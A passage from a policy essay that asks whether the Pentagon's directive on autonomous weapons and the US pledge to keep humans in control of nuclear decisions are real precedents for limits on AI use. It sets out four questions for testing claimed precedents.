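A sceptic could object that the Pentagon is licensing itself, whereas a nuclear power company gets its licence from a separate regulator. The Pentagon can also waive the senior review or rewrite the rules by itself, and there is no public record of its reviewers ever refusing a weapon.

Some of these points are less damaging than others. Many licensing systems allow exceptions in emergencies. Medicines regulators, for example, can authorise an unapproved drug during an epidemic without making their ordinary approvals worthless. But they usually announce such decisions, whereas the Pentagon only has to notify committees of Congress about a waiver.

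The directive has lasted for fourteen years under three presidents, even though it is easy to rewrite and any of them could have had it cancelled. The 2023 version kept the senior review, and President Trump's June 2026 memorandum ordered an update rather than a repeal. This suggests that the department finds the procedure useful, or at least tolerable.

The objections about secrecy and the lack of an independent regulator are harder to answer. Unless the authority sometimes refuses applicants who badly want permission, a licensing system doesn't show that a state can restrain itself, and there is no evidence of such a refusal here. The sceptic therefore seems right that the directive is weak evidence of how a government would behave under pressure. It is still an example of how to write a rule on autonomy, with definitions, exemptions and criteria that other regulators could copy or improve.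 The Senate committee's draft would make it a better precedent by putting the review into law.

### A short test for claimed precedents

Four questions help to judge whether an existing rule is a precedent for a tool-only limit:

- Does it forbid the machine to perform the function, or only set conditions?
- Does it apply without waivers?
- Does it bind anyone beyond one ministry?
- Does it cost the state something it wants?

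The directive is weak evidence that states accept tool-only limits on AI. It sets conditions on weapons that choose and attack targets on their own but does not forbid them, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the most demanding conditions. It binds only the Department of Defense, so other US agencies, such as the CIA, do not have to follow it. Complying with it does take the military some time and money.

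The 2022 promise to keep a human in the loop for nuclear decisions is better evidence than the directive that states accept tool-only limits. It bars machines from carrying out the critical steps alone, so it is a tool-only limit for those steps. Horowitz quotes it as applying "in all cases", and it contains no waiver, though a later administration could drop it.

It is less clear whether the promise binds anyone outside the Department of Defense, because it is written as a commitment by the United States but appears in a Pentagon policy document. Other governments have expressed similar views. According to the White House's account of their November 2024 meeting, President Biden and President Xi affirmed the need for human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association (2026) reported that many participants at a 2026 UN exchange on military AI in Geneva said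 humans must make such decisions.

But in November 2025, a UN committee passed a resolution on AI in nuclear command systems by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. The United States apparently voted against it, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. On a broader resolution about military AI, the American delegation objected to "the unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The United States seems willing to make the nuclear promise on its own, but reluctant to let the United Nations turn it into a shared rule.

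States probably give up little by making the promise, because few leaders would want a machine that could start a nuclear war without them. They do give up something, since a system that retaliated automatically might deter a surprise attack.
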